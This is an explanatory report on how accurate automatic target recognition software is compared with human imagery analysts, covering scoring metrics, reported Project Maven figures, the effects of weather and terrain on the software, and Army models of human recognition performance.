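# Accuracy of machine target recognition compared with human analysts, and the effect of bad weather and bad data

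## What do recognition software and imagery analysts do, and how is accuracy counted?

Target recognition means finding and naming objects of military interest in sensor data. Trained people called imagery analysts do this by eye. Software that does it is called automatic target recognition, or ATR. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) traces ATR back to the detection of enemy bombers in radar data during the Second World War. Most current ATR software is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled example pictures. Armed forces run it on drone video, satellite photographs, thermal images and radar images, as the United States does in Project Maven.

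The comparison between recognition software and human analysts has several numerical answers, because the count of mistakes depends on how specific a label the task requires, how sure the software or analyst must be before answering, and who decided what was actually in the picture.

### One image, from sensor to report

GATR, a Lockheed Martin system, uses a neural network to find and identify objects in satellite images. The images are sent from a commercial satellite company's server to rented cloud computers, where the network searches them. The system records each object's type, date, time, sensor and location in a database, which supplies the results to analysts. Its attraction is speed. Using a single graphics processor, Chern and colleagues searched the 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania for gas-fracking wells in two hours. A search of Crimea for aircraft took 12 hours because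 aircraft need finer images, and it found some unexpected crop dusters.

One of the two network designs in GATR, Faster R-CNN, works in two steps. It first proposes rectangular boxes where an object seems likely. It then compares the contents of each box with the classes it learned in training, adjusts the edges, and attaches a name and a score between 0 and 1. The program discards duplicates and boxes that score below a set threshold, then lists the rest. The scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, so boxes scored 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. The network can only use the names it was trained on, so it gives an unfamiliar object either a wrong name or no box.

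An analyst's work starts before there is an image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Professional Certification Imagery Analysis* (2025), the current outline for certifying US analysts, covers requesting the right images, researching earlier reports and other sources, interpreting the images, and writing the intelligence product. Interpretation has a weight of 28%, slightly more than research.

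The Cold War terms in the *Glossary of NPIC Terminology* (NPIC, 1967), from the US National Photographic Interpretation Center, are still a good guide to how analysts examine imagery. A scan is a careful viewing of one mission's photography, while a search goes through all the photography of an area for one type of target. Analysts kept files of earlier pictures of a place to compare with new ones. They looked for a signature, a combination of features that together point to one kind of target, because a single feature was not enough for a positive identification.

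The analyst then states a level of confidence in words. At NPIC, "firm" meant that the evidence was sufficient for a definite identification. "Probable" meant that the evidence was strong and other explanations were quite doubtful, and "possible" meant that the explanation was reasonable and more likely than the others considered. Analysts reporting a ship must also give its type, role, heading and speed, and should add any activity such as loading or refuelling, according to *NATO Target Reporting Categories*, a guide from the aerial photograph archive NCAP.

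Much of this work depends on information outside the picture. NGA expects analysts to be able to explain how other sources can increase accuracy and confidence. The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Imagery Intelligence* (2002) warns that images sometimes go straight to a commander without any check against other intelligence, and that a single unevaluated source has a strong potential to mislead. A test that gives an analyst one picture and no other sources therefore measures only part of the analyst's normal work.

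### Three tasks of rising difficulty

Detection means establishing that something is there. Recognition means naming its class, such as a tank rather than a lorry, and identification means naming its type, such as a T-72. Each step depends on smaller features than the one before, so an image can be good enough for detection but not for identification.

Analysts rate each image from 0 to 9 by the interpretation tasks it allows. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) matches these levels to ground resolution, roughly the size of the smallest visible detail. Level 1 corresponds to a resolution coarser than 9 metres, level 5 to between 0.75 and 1.2 metres, and level 9 to finer than 10 centimetres. According to the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an analyst can detect a large ocean-going vessel or tell runways from taxiways in a level 1 image. Level 0 covers images that nobody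 can interpret because the resolution is very poor or something blocks the view.

The terms are less settled than the scale. NPIC used "recognize" to mean establishing that an object was known before, which is unrelated to the modern middle task. Radar researchers have used "detection" inconsistently, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. The classical radar system, proposed at Lincoln Laboratory in 1993, first discards the parts of a scene that obviously hold no target, then separates real targets from natural clutter among the remaining patches, and finally classifies what is left. Early papers often called only the first step detection, while later ones include the second. "Classification" can mean assigning a target to anything from a broad category to an exact model.

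In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested current detectors on film of T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, cars and vans. They scored all of these as one class, "vehicle", because the civilian pictures used in training contain no tanks. As they acknowledge, even a perfect score on that test would leave a human operator to judge whether the vehicle is a threat.

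### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light. Its pictures are detailed and resemble what the eye sees, but it needs daylight and a clear view.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in the dark. A target warmer than its background looks brighter, and a cooler one looks darker. When the target and background give off about the same amount of radiation, the contrast between them disappears, an effect that NPIC called crossover.

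Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes it collects along a flight path. It works by day or night and through cloud. Because the image is a map of echoes, it looks different from what the eye would see. Its geometry is distorted, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers it. Zhou and colleagues name the gap between radar echoes and ordinary appearance as one of the main reasons for developing automatic methods. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) list SAR's cost, size and power consumption as drawbacks, and note that it is an active sensor, so its transmissions reveal its position.

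### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a set of images shows 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and an analyst or a program has to identify the tanks. The arithmetic is the same for both, and the numbers are invented.

| | Really a tank | Really something else |
|---|---|---|
| Called a tank | 80 (hits) | 40 (false alarms) |
| Not called a tank | 20 (misses) | 860 (correct rejections) |

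Recall is the share of real targets that are found, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 80 of 120, or 67%. The false alarm rate, counted here as the share of non-targets that are flagged, is 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. With 80 targets found and 860 non-targets correctly left unflagged, it is 940 of 1,000, or 94%.

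All four numbers describe the same performance. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 94%, and a critic could just as truthfully object that every third "tank" is something else. Overall accuracy flatters most when targets are rare: a program that never called anything a tank would score 90% on this set, with a recall of zero. (How rare the targets are, the base rate, also drives precision.)

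The threshold moves these figures without any change in the software. Lower it, and the program might flag 90 of the tanks along with 90 other vehicles. Recall rises to 90% and precision drops to 50%. In GATR the user makes this choice, and the default sits where a combined score called F1 is highest. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which comes to 73% for the table above. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. That is a convenient convention, and there is no particular reason why it should suit a given military task.

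Analysts also have thresholds, though they are less visible. If the scorer counts "possible" tanks as a yes instead of only "firm" ones, the analyst's recall goes up and precision probably goes down. A program can be rerun at every threshold to produce a curve of recall against precision. An analyst who gives one yes or no per object produces a single point, and a fair comparison has to set that point against the program's curve.

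In a search of open country, nobody can count all the things that are not targets, so the table's cell for correct rejections stays empty and overall accuracy can't be calculated. False alarms are then counted per image or per square kilometre. Chern and colleagues tested GATR on 1,312 fracking wells in 452 images covering 1,017 square kilometres, and reported a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.84. That works out at about 1,180 hits, 130 misses and 225 false alarms, or one false alarm per two images and per 4.5 square kilometres.

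### Overlap and average precision

A detector also has to put its box in the right place. Testers compare its box with the one in the ground truth, the record of what was in the scene. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives a score called intersection over union (IoU). IoU is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap. By convention, a box with the right label counts as a hit if its IoU is at least 0.5.

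To calculate average precision (AP), the tester ranks all the boxes by score, works down from the most confident, notes the precision reached at each level of recall, and averages those precisions. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all object classes. The number in a label such as AP@0.5 is the overlap required, and AP@0.5:0.95 is an average over requirements from 0.5 to a very strict 0.95.

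The result usually appears with a percent sign, but there is no set of answers of which it is the share that were right. It averages over every threshold, including many that no user would choose, and it mixes finding the object with drawing the box well. The best detector that Liezenga and colleagues tested scored 29.3% at AP@0.5. This does not mean that it missed seven vehicles in ten. Under AP@0.5:0.95 the same model, on the same frames, scored 15.9%. (None of the models had trained on military images, so neither figure describes a fielded system.)

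Some of the loss came from gun barrels. The ground truth box around a tank included the barrel, but the software, which had been trained on civilian vehicles, boxed only the rest. If a barrel points diagonally across the picture and the software's box covers 70% of the true box's length and height, the overlap is 0.7 times 0.7, or 0.49, just under the threshold. The box then counts as a false alarm and the tank as a miss, even though the software found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that this kind of misalignment matters in operations, where detecting the vehicle is what matters most.

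For wells, GATR's mAP was 0.92, higher than both its recall and its precision at the default threshold. Chern and colleagues found that relaxing the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 improved the mAP. mAP scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare unless the tests use the same overlap rule, classes and images.

### Who makes the ground truth

Image labels are most reliable when the people making the images placed the objects there themselves. MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles, was made this way. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, the radar imaged the vehicles from all sides, in steps of one degree, at a resolution of one foot. The records list nearly all the vehicles by serial number, including three different T-72s, so these labels are correct even if the image is unreadable. However, the usual test covers only ten types of vehicle,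 and every developer knows the test set in advance, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf consider unrealistic.

More often, annotators look at the pictures and draw the boxes. For GATR they labelled 12,214 wells in 404 hours, about two minutes each. In North America they could start from the approximate positions given in official drilling permits. Chern and colleagues found no records for Russia, so they searched Siberian oil fields in Google Earth for what appeared to be fracking wells and labelled 1,906 from the images alone.

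With labels of that kind, a recall of 90% means that the software found 90% of the wells the annotators had marked. A well that the annotators overlooked cannot count as missed, and if the software finds it, the detection counts as a false alarm. The annotators also removed objects hidden by cloud when they cleaned up the data, so the score does not measure how many wells the software would miss under cloud. The test images did include snow and other seasonal changes.

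The same problem affects the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. If analysts made the ground truth by looking at the same pictures, scoring other analysts against it measures how much people agree, and an error they all share counts as correct.

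## Where do the reported figures for fielded systems come from?

The best-known accuracy figures for recognition software in military use concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software later began analyzing satellite images too. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that helps staff choose targets and weapons, now combines the software's detections with other intelligence on a map. The reported percentages describe the image software, not the whole platform.

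The oldest reported figures come from a December 2017 trial, described in a Defense One report that Government Executive also ran as *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Bloomberg published a comparison of machines with people in early 2024. Many readers saw it second-hand, in York (2024), *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, or in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

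Nearly all the other figures come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She repeated some of them in an interview with The Wire China, and others appear in two reviews, The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026) and Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). Manson also wrote the Bloomberg article, so apart from the 2017 trial, the public record depends largely on one reporter's sources. Kraus praises her neutrality and her hundreds of interviews, but says her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

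| Reported result | Task and setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% correct, then about 80% | People, cars and types of building in drone video, December 2017 | Government Executive |
| About 60% correct, against 84% for people | Tanks, or "objects", by early 2024 | York; *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| 30% correct | Tanks in snow, with no figure for people | York |
| 70% correct, falling to 30% | Software moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |
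| "Detection scores" of 10 to 30% | Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | The Wire China |
| More than half of detections wrong | Drone video in Somalia, early in the project | Kraus |
| Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Long after the system's first use for Ukraine | *Point, click, destroy* |

None of these accounts gives the number of test images, the name of the scorer or the rule for a correct answer. Only the last two rows concern false alarms.

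### The drone trial of 2017

The trial used the ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. The software named objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team updated it six times in roughly eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, told Government Executive that the updates were necessary because a new site could differ from the thousands of hours of archived regional video used to train the software. It could have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that the older videos did not show. He considered the first five days of any deployment essential for this kind of adjustment.

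The 80% is therefore a result for software that its makers had just adapted to the test site. It may be a fair guide to the second week at the same site. For the first day somewhere else, the earlier 60% is probably a better guide, though even that figure came after a few days in the field. The report does not describe how the team divided its video between updating the software and testing it. If the team tested each new version on the same video it had used for the update, the result would be too high even for that site.

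Manson's account of the same period is much less flattering. By the end of 2017, Kraus writes, the team had deployed its software in Somalia, where special operators at first found it useless and disconnected it. (It isn't clear how this deployment relates to the trial that Defense One described.) The operators later found some use for it with a contractor's help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. In Somalia the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

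Software can find 80% of the objects in a video even if most of its detections are false. Suppose 100 people and vehicles pass through the video, and the software correctly marks 80 of them but also marks 90 bushes, rocks and clouds. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 80%, but 90 of its 170 detections, or 53%, are false. A general describing the share of objects found and an operator describing the share of detections that were correct could therefore give very different figures and both be right. It is unknown whether this happened with Maven, because neither account defines its percentage.

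Video adds another ambiguity, because recall can be counted by frame or by vehicle. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) that the early software examined each frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. If a lorry stays in view for 100 frames and gets a box in 60 of them, recall is 60% by frame but 100% by vehicle, since the lorry had a box at some point. A smoother display could raise the per-frame figure a good deal without the software finding any more lorries.

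### Sixty per cent against 84

Of these results, only Bloomberg's compares the software with people, and the two second-hand accounts of it describe the task differently. York reports that soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software is closer to 60%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same percentages for "objects" and describes the people as analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

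"Identify a tank" could mean two things. The soldiers may have looked at a picture of one vehicle and said what it was, which is what this report calls recognition or identification. Or they may have searched a large image for any tanks, which requires detection first. A program can be quite good at the first task but poor at the second.

If people and software searched the same images for the same tanks, people missed 16 of every 100 and the software missed 40, two and a half times as many. But these figures cover only images of actual tanks. Without knowing how often each also mistook something else for a tank, we can't tell whether people were better at recognizing tanks or just more willing to report them.

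It would also help to know how the tanks' true positions were established. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts that the corps developed the Maven Smart System during an exercise series named Scarlet Dragon. If the 84% comes from an exercise, the organisers could have known the position and type of every vehicle. If it comes from pictures of a real war, other analysts probably labelled the vehicles by eye, and the 84% would partly measure how often analysts agree with each other.

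Manson's later remarks make the 84% figure for humans harder to interpret. She told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to work out how to test an algorithm's accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for humans. One possible explanation for such an exact figure is that the corps measured its own people at some point, while the central team had no equivalent measurement. If so, the 84% applies to one formation, perhaps to one exercise, and it would be a mistake to use it as the general success rate of imagery analysts.

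York gives 30% for the software in snow but no figure for the soldiers, which is not enough to support the common inference that snow widens the machine's disadvantage. Snow can also hide a vehicle's outline and tracks from a person. York doesn't give the type of sensor either.

All these numbers describe the software as it was in early 2024 or earlier. Neither Manson's interviews nor the reviews of her book include a newer comparison with people.

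### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

Moving the software to another country lowered its scores about as much as snow did. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

Manson's own description in The Wire China differs slightly. She put the Philippine figure at 30% "or lower", and said that the objects had changed as well as the background. If the team wanted the software to find boats and vehicles that it had never trained on, the jungle was only part of the problem, and more pictures of people in forests would have fixed only part of it. She also said that the software couldn't recognise anything there, which cannot be literally true if it was right 30% of the time, but is probably a fair report of how the result seemed to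 its users.

The two percentages may not come from a single test repeated in a second place. The review uses the plural "models", so they could be averages over several programs, or they could be round numbers from someone's memory. But rounding can't explain a drop of 40 percentage points, and Shanahan's 2017 remarks about scrub and animals also suggest a drop. The evidence that Maven's software lost much of its accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

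### Ukraine and the overnight retraining

In February 2022 the US European Command, with people from the 18th Airborne Corps, set up a cell to find Russian forces and pass their locations to Ukraine. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Maven's developers had not adapted the software to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that it performed badly at first.

Manson listed the software's failures for The Wire China: it could not recognise tanks, recognise objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The turret problem ruled out battle damage assessment, which means judging from images whether a strike has worked. If the software gives a wreck and a working tank the same label, a second missile can be fired at a destroyed target, and any count of the enemy's remaining strength will be too high.

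According to her, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. She seems to mean a success rate, not the score a network attaches to each box, because she gave the figure in an answer about accuracy.

The drop also doesn't show how much snow reduces accuracy, because terrain, season and type of target all changed at once between the software's earlier deployments and its use in Ukraine in winter. To isolate the effect of snow, a tester would need pictures of the same vehicles at the same place with and without it.

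The Americans began the repair by redirecting satellites and collecting more pictures, above all of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They called Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers to demand better algorithms, and the suppliers retrained them overnight. The column was presumably convenient training data, since it offered many examples of the right vehicles in the right weather and left little doubt about what they were. But a program trained on tanks in a line on an open road may still do poorly on tanks under trees, which are harder to see.

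The scores then began to recover, Manson said, but it took time; "overnight" describes only a single round of retraining. Kraus says the regular flow of locations to Ukraine began in May, about three months after the invasion, once the corps had dealt with early technical problems. During 2021 and 2022 the programme reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and training one could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

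No public account gives the success rate of the retrained software. On some days the corps passed on 70 "points of interest", a term its lawyers could distinguish from targets, and on the busiest day it passed on 267. These counts show that the system had become productive, but they don't show how accurate it was, because no one has published how many of the 267 locations held what the corps had reported.

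The review in The Economist reports that Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, someone has to dismiss 1,000 false detections in an area ten kilometres on each side. The rate is about 45 times GATR's in its search for fracking wells, though wells are large, distinctive and stationary. The high rate may be partly deliberate, because an operator who fears missing a rocket launcher and has analysts to check the results can reasonably choose a low threshold.

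### Chinese ships

In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels. These were surprisingly hard to get. The US Navy's submarine-hunting P-8 aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission, and the team had to overcome some resistance before it could keep the data. The team also added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys, port cameras and infrared systems, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

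The results were uneven. Algorithms first used to search satellite pictures for things like tanks now had to run on drones and search the sea for ships. They could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and in the summer of 2025 the developers demonstrated this to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such a demonstration shows that the software can succeed, but not how often. Manson gave The Wire China no percentage, saying only that accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be, despite the enormous amount of data.

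One cause is spray on the camera lens. Some drone boats have only one camera, and a single drop on its lens can make the software lose a ship it was tracking. A second camera might help, but more training pictures of destroyers would not help much.

Other causes were organisational. Bateman and Manson describe late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting, and great difficulty fitting the algorithms onto many different drone models. Some drone makers saw no need for Maven's software because they had their own, although Manson understands that they trained it on far less data. Anyone reporting an accuracy figure for "Maven on drones" would therefore have to specify the drone and the software version as well as the ship.

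People in the programme also told Manson that the US military would accept a higher risk of error at sea than on land. She told Hendrix that a miss at sea hits water rather than civilians in a city. This argument holds only if civilian ships have had time to leave the area, and American vessels would still be at risk if the software mistook them for Chinese ones.

### What officials have released

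Official statements about Maven's performance mostly concern speed and volume. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an NGA official told Manson (2026) that computer vision helped raise the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, raised it to 5,000. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, credited the software with helping analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in 2003.

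These may all be real gains, but they don't bear on the error rate, and a constant error rate becomes more costly as volume grows. If one target in 20 is wrong, a force that hits 100 a day makes five such mistakes, and a force that hits 1,000 makes 50. (The one in 20 is invented. No official has published the real share.)

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the weaker claim that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the system's design, in which everyone works from the same live picture and people can validate the labels that the software assigns. These features could well keep quality up, but that depends on how carefully people validate the labels under time pressure, which would have to be measured.

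The Pentagon has an office for testing weapons under realistic conditions, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but Manson's interviews and the two reviews of her book cite no results from it, the Government Accountability Office or the Pentagon's Inspector General. Secrecy explains at least part of this absence. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 controversy over Google's involvement, Kraus writes, and its budget is classified. CSET left the system's details out of its study, saying they were not appropriate to publish while the system is in operational use. Secrecy has a sound military purpose, since an enemy who knew that snow or a missing turret defeats the software would know how to hide. But it also prevents outsiders from checking claims about the system, whether favourable or unfavourable.

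The programme's philosophy is also part of the explanation. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven from 2017 until late 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars. According to Manson, he always argued that fielding AI before it was ready was the only way to improve it and to build users' trust and experience. The fast updates of 2017 and 2022 give his argument some support, because in both cases the software needed video or pictures from the new place. But accuracy is hard to measure in war, because nobody can inspect every object behind enemy lines and record what it was. The teams that learned fastest from the battlefield may therefore also have had the weakest ground truth for measuring their progress.

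### The claims for improvement

Maven's defenders do not deny the early failures, but several argue that the percentages don't measure how well the software serves its purpose. Members of the team told Manson that comparing algorithms with humans is misleading, because software can search far more territory than people could, and people can then check what it finds. On this view, even a recall of 60% is a gain in places where nobody would otherwise have looked. The argument is good for wide searches but weaker where analysts already watch the video closely, as they do before a strike. It also assumes that the person checking can tell true finds from false ones.

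*Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The man had been visible for 40 seconds. The team later ran Maven on the same video, and the software detected him in less than a second. People in the programme understandably found this persuasive, but the team ran the test because they already knew there was a shepherd to find. The review also does not mention how many other detection boxes were on the screen at the time. If many of them were false, the analyst might still have taken a while to notice the correct one.

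One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the project had not suffered delays in putting AI on drone video. Maven was not involved in the strike. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But in Bloomberg's comparison, the machine was well behind people at identifying tanks in early 2024. A Google engineer who had opposed her company's part in Maven objected that people always promise that AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus finds her complaint too sweeping, since software can save lives by spotting civilians whom people have missed, but he thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

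## How well do trained people recognise targets in military imagery?

Army laboratories have tested people on this task since the 1950s, mostly to predict how far away a soldier with a given sight could tell a tank from a lorry. Scores range from little better than guessing to nearly perfect, sometimes for the same people. They depend on how much detail the image shows, which vehicles the observers have to tell apart, how well they know those vehicles and how long they have to look. Bloomberg gave none of this information with the 84% it reported for soldiers.

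### Johnson's line pairs

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night vision laboratory, had people view scale models of military vehicles and charts of dark and light bars through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He noted the finest bars they could still see as separate, then calculated how many pairs of those bars, one dark and one light, would fit across the model's smaller dimension. This is the number of line pairs, or cycles, on target.

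*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the numbers at which Johnson's observers, as a group, succeeded half the time. The last column of the table gives later US Army values, which Leachtenauer listed in a paper for the optics society SPIE. These values use the geometric mean of height and width instead of the smaller dimension.

| Task | A correct answer | Line pairs, 1958 | Line pairs, revised |
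|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Orientation | It is facing left | 1.4 ± 0.35 | none |
| Recognition | It is a tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Identification | It is a T-72 | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 6.0 |

If four line pairs span a vehicle 2.4 metres high, each pair covers 60 centimetres, and with 6.4 pairs each covers 37.5 centimetres. Johnson meant the numbers as a rough guide for his own branch, according to Sjaardema and colleagues, but others needed such a guide too, and it soon came into wide use.

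A 50% point isn't much use without a curve around it. If N is the number of line pairs on the target, and N50 is the number that gives a 50% chance of success, the standard curve is

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), with r = N/N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

For identification, N50 is 6.4. If an image puts eight line pairs on the vehicle, r is 1.25, E is 3.575, and the probability of a correct identification, P, is 69%. At twice the distance, the same soldier using the same sight has only four line pairs on the vehicle, so r is 0.625, E is about 3.14, and P falls to 19%.

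The exact steepness is less certain than the formula suggests. Johnson and his colleague Lawson published the first equation of this kind in 1974, and other researchers have changed the details since. Leachtenauer writes that 90% success takes 1.75 times as many line pairs as 50% success, which agrees with the constants above. But he also quotes two fixed exponents, 1.73 and 3.73. With an exponent of 1.73, the two answers in the example become 60% and 31%.

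### The Targeting Task Performance metric

Johnson's count depends only on the finest detail that an observer can see. If two cameras can both just show the same fine bars, Johnson's method rates them as equal, even if one shows the wheels and turret with much stronger contrast. People will do better with the higher-contrast camera. For the same reason, the method can't predict how much sharpening an image by computer will help.

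Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, describe the Army's replacement. For every fineness of detail ξ, they compare the contrast C between target and background with the lowest contrast, CTF(ξ), that a person can see through that camera and display. They then add up the results over all the detail that is visible:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ.

The square root limits how much contrast far above what the eye needs can add to TTP. Multiplying TTP by the target's size and dividing by its distance gives a number of cycles, which goes into the same kind of curve as before. The 50% point is called V50, and the exponent is E = 1.51 + 0.24r. This curve is much flatter, and for the two values of r in the earlier example it gives 60% and 31%, the same as Leachtenauer's lowest exponent.

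In the laboratory's own identification tests, which varied blur, noise and contrast, TTP predictions missed the soldiers' scores by 5 percentage points on average and 21 at worst, compared with 10 and 32 for Johnson's method. The developers ran this comparison themselves, but the gap is large, and they called the older criteria "fundamentally flawed" in a journal article, *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004). By 2011 TTP was the standard US Army model, according to *TOD to TTP calibration* (2011). Hixson, Miller and Mazz (2017) report in *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations* that the Army's combat simulations had adopted a version of it for all imaging sensors, with new criteria for towns and for people.

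Older Johnson values are still used, so conversions between them and Targeting Task Performance (TTP) values are common. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004) found in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* that one Johnson line pair corresponds to about 2.7 TTP cycles for recognition and identification.

Both methods are for cameras that record reflected light or heat. A radar image is a map of echoes, so there is no reason to expect the same number of line pairs to be enough. None of the percentages in this section should serve as a human baseline for radar.

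### Soldiers and twelve armoured vehicles

The experiments behind TTP show how well soldiers can do under good conditions. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs used 9 to 23 active-duty soldiers per experiment, 15 on average, all experienced with thermal imagers. The soldiers learned to identify 12 tracked military vehicles, including the Russian T-55, T-62 and T-72 tanks and the American M60, and had to score at least 95% on a test before taking part. The researchers had photographed each vehicle from 12 angles at 125 metres, in thermal and visible light. They blurred the pictures, added noise or reduced the contrast, and asked the soldiers to name each vehicle.

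Scores rose as the pictures got clearer, but the group average levelled off at about 90%. Some individuals reached 100% on clean images. The remaining 10% of mistakes did not depend on image quality, training or apparent motivation (there were prizes for the best scores). This plateau is a little odd, since everyone had passed at 95%, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs don't explain it. They say they don't know whether soldiers make these mistakes in the field.

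When the researchers removed the T-55 and T-62 tanks and the M109 self-propelled gun, the remaining nine vehicles became easier to identify, and V50 fell from 23.3 to 20.0 cycles. The two tanks look like the T-72, and the M109 looks a lot like the Russian 2S3, another gun in the set. By the TTP curve, pictures that give 50% success with twelve vehicles would give about 57% with nine, even with the same soldiers and the same pictures of those nine.

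Analysts often ask Vollmerhausen and Jacobs at what range a given sensor lets a soldier identify a T-72. They reject the question because the answer depends on what else the vehicle might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqis had T-72s, while Egypt, on the American side, owned both Russian T-62s and American M60s. A gunner could tell a T-72 from an M60 at a longer range than from a T-62, so his safe firing range depended partly on which tanks the Egyptians had brought.

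Scoring rules matter as well. In a recognition test, a soldier who takes a T-72 for an American Sheridan gets full marks, because both count as tanks. Guessing also helps more when there are fewer choices: a soldier who can see nothing at all will be right 8% of the time with 12 vehicles, 33% with three classes and 50% with two. Researchers correct for this by calculating

(measured score − chance) / (1 − chance).

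A raw score of 84% becomes 83% if there were 12 possible answers, but only 68% if there were two.

Experiments disagree on whether people recognise targets better in thermal or visible images. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that soldiers needed fewer resolved cycles on thermal images than on visible ones, 20.8 against 28. O'Connor found the opposite in a 2003 study of 12 tanks, summarised by Sjaardema and colleagues, in which observers needed 11.5 line pairs for infrared and 7.5 for visible light. He suspected that the infrared images were harder because they lost details such as paint colour. His tests also left out fuel drums and other giveaways, which made the tanks harder to tell apart. Neither result shows which sensor works at longer range, because that also depends on how many cycles each sensor can resolve across the target.

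### Training and terrain

Valeton and Bijl (1995), in *Target Acquisition*, tested military and civilian observers at the Dutch research institute TNO, using thermal recordings of vehicles from a 1990 NATO field trial. The vehicles were one to four kilometres away. One observer named 69% of them correctly after a few training sessions and 96% by the end of training.

They could track this improvement with a confusion matrix, a table that compares each vehicle's true name with the names the observer gave it. Two observers can both score 69% and have quite different matrices. If one confuses two types of enemy tank and the other confuses enemy tanks with friendly ones, the second needs retraining much more urgently.

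American experiments also found that training helps. O'Kane and O'Connor tested software that teaches soldiers the shapes and positions of hot engines and exhausts, and found that it significantly improved vehicle recognition among 109 soldiers at Fort Hood. But trained people still differ in skill. In the *Target Identification Predictor Study*, the classroom scores of 208 junior soldiers, together with a test of finding simple figures hidden in complex ones, accounted for only 33% of the variation in their skill at identifying targets.

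The terrain in the Dutch recordings also had a large effect. On some approach routes, an observer's score went up and down with distance instead of falling steadily, as the ground hid and revealed parts of the vehicle. The scores were steadier when observers saw the pictures in sequence, as if the vehicle were driving towards them. Thermal camouflage made no difference for two of the vehicles and was very effective on a third.

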